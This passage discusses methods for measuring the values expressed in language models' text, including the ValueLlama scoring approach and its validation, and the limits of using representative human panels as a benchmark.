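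Ye and colleagues instead measure values from a model's own text. One language model breaks the text into short statements about what the writer notices or wants. Another, called ValueLlama, estimates the probability that each statement supports a value and the probability that it opposes it. The statement's score for that value is the first probability minus the second. A wish to do well in an exam might score 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 for achievement. The method then averages the scores for each value over the relevant statements.

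ValueLlama correctly identified whether a statement supported or opposed a value in 91.5% of 200 test items. That is a good result on short, clear statements, but there is less evidence that the whole method works on ordinary writing. The researchers tried it on 791 blogs written by people and compared the results with those of an older tool that counts words associated with each value. For the four value groups, the correlations between the two tools were only 0.04 to 0.09. The older tool may be the worse one, since counting words misses context, but such low correlations do little to confirm the new one. The results also depend on what the model is asked to write, because advice about a sick parent calls for more caring than a business plan does. The language models that do the measuring may also share the tested model's mistakes.

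A representative panel is a better standard for checking a model's predictions of what people value, but good panels are hard to recruit. Epstein and colleagues used quotas to match the American population when collecting feeds, but fell 17 people short of their target of 109 for the oldest age group. They made up the difference by sampling extra posts from 17 of the older people they had recruited. Quotas also can't guarantee that people who join paid online studies hold the same values as people who don't. In addition, people may give survey answers that make them look good.

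Even a perfect panel can show only whether a model knows what people value, not which values should guide its advice. Tradition, for example, ranks low in most countries, but that doesn't justify a model talking a user out of going to church.
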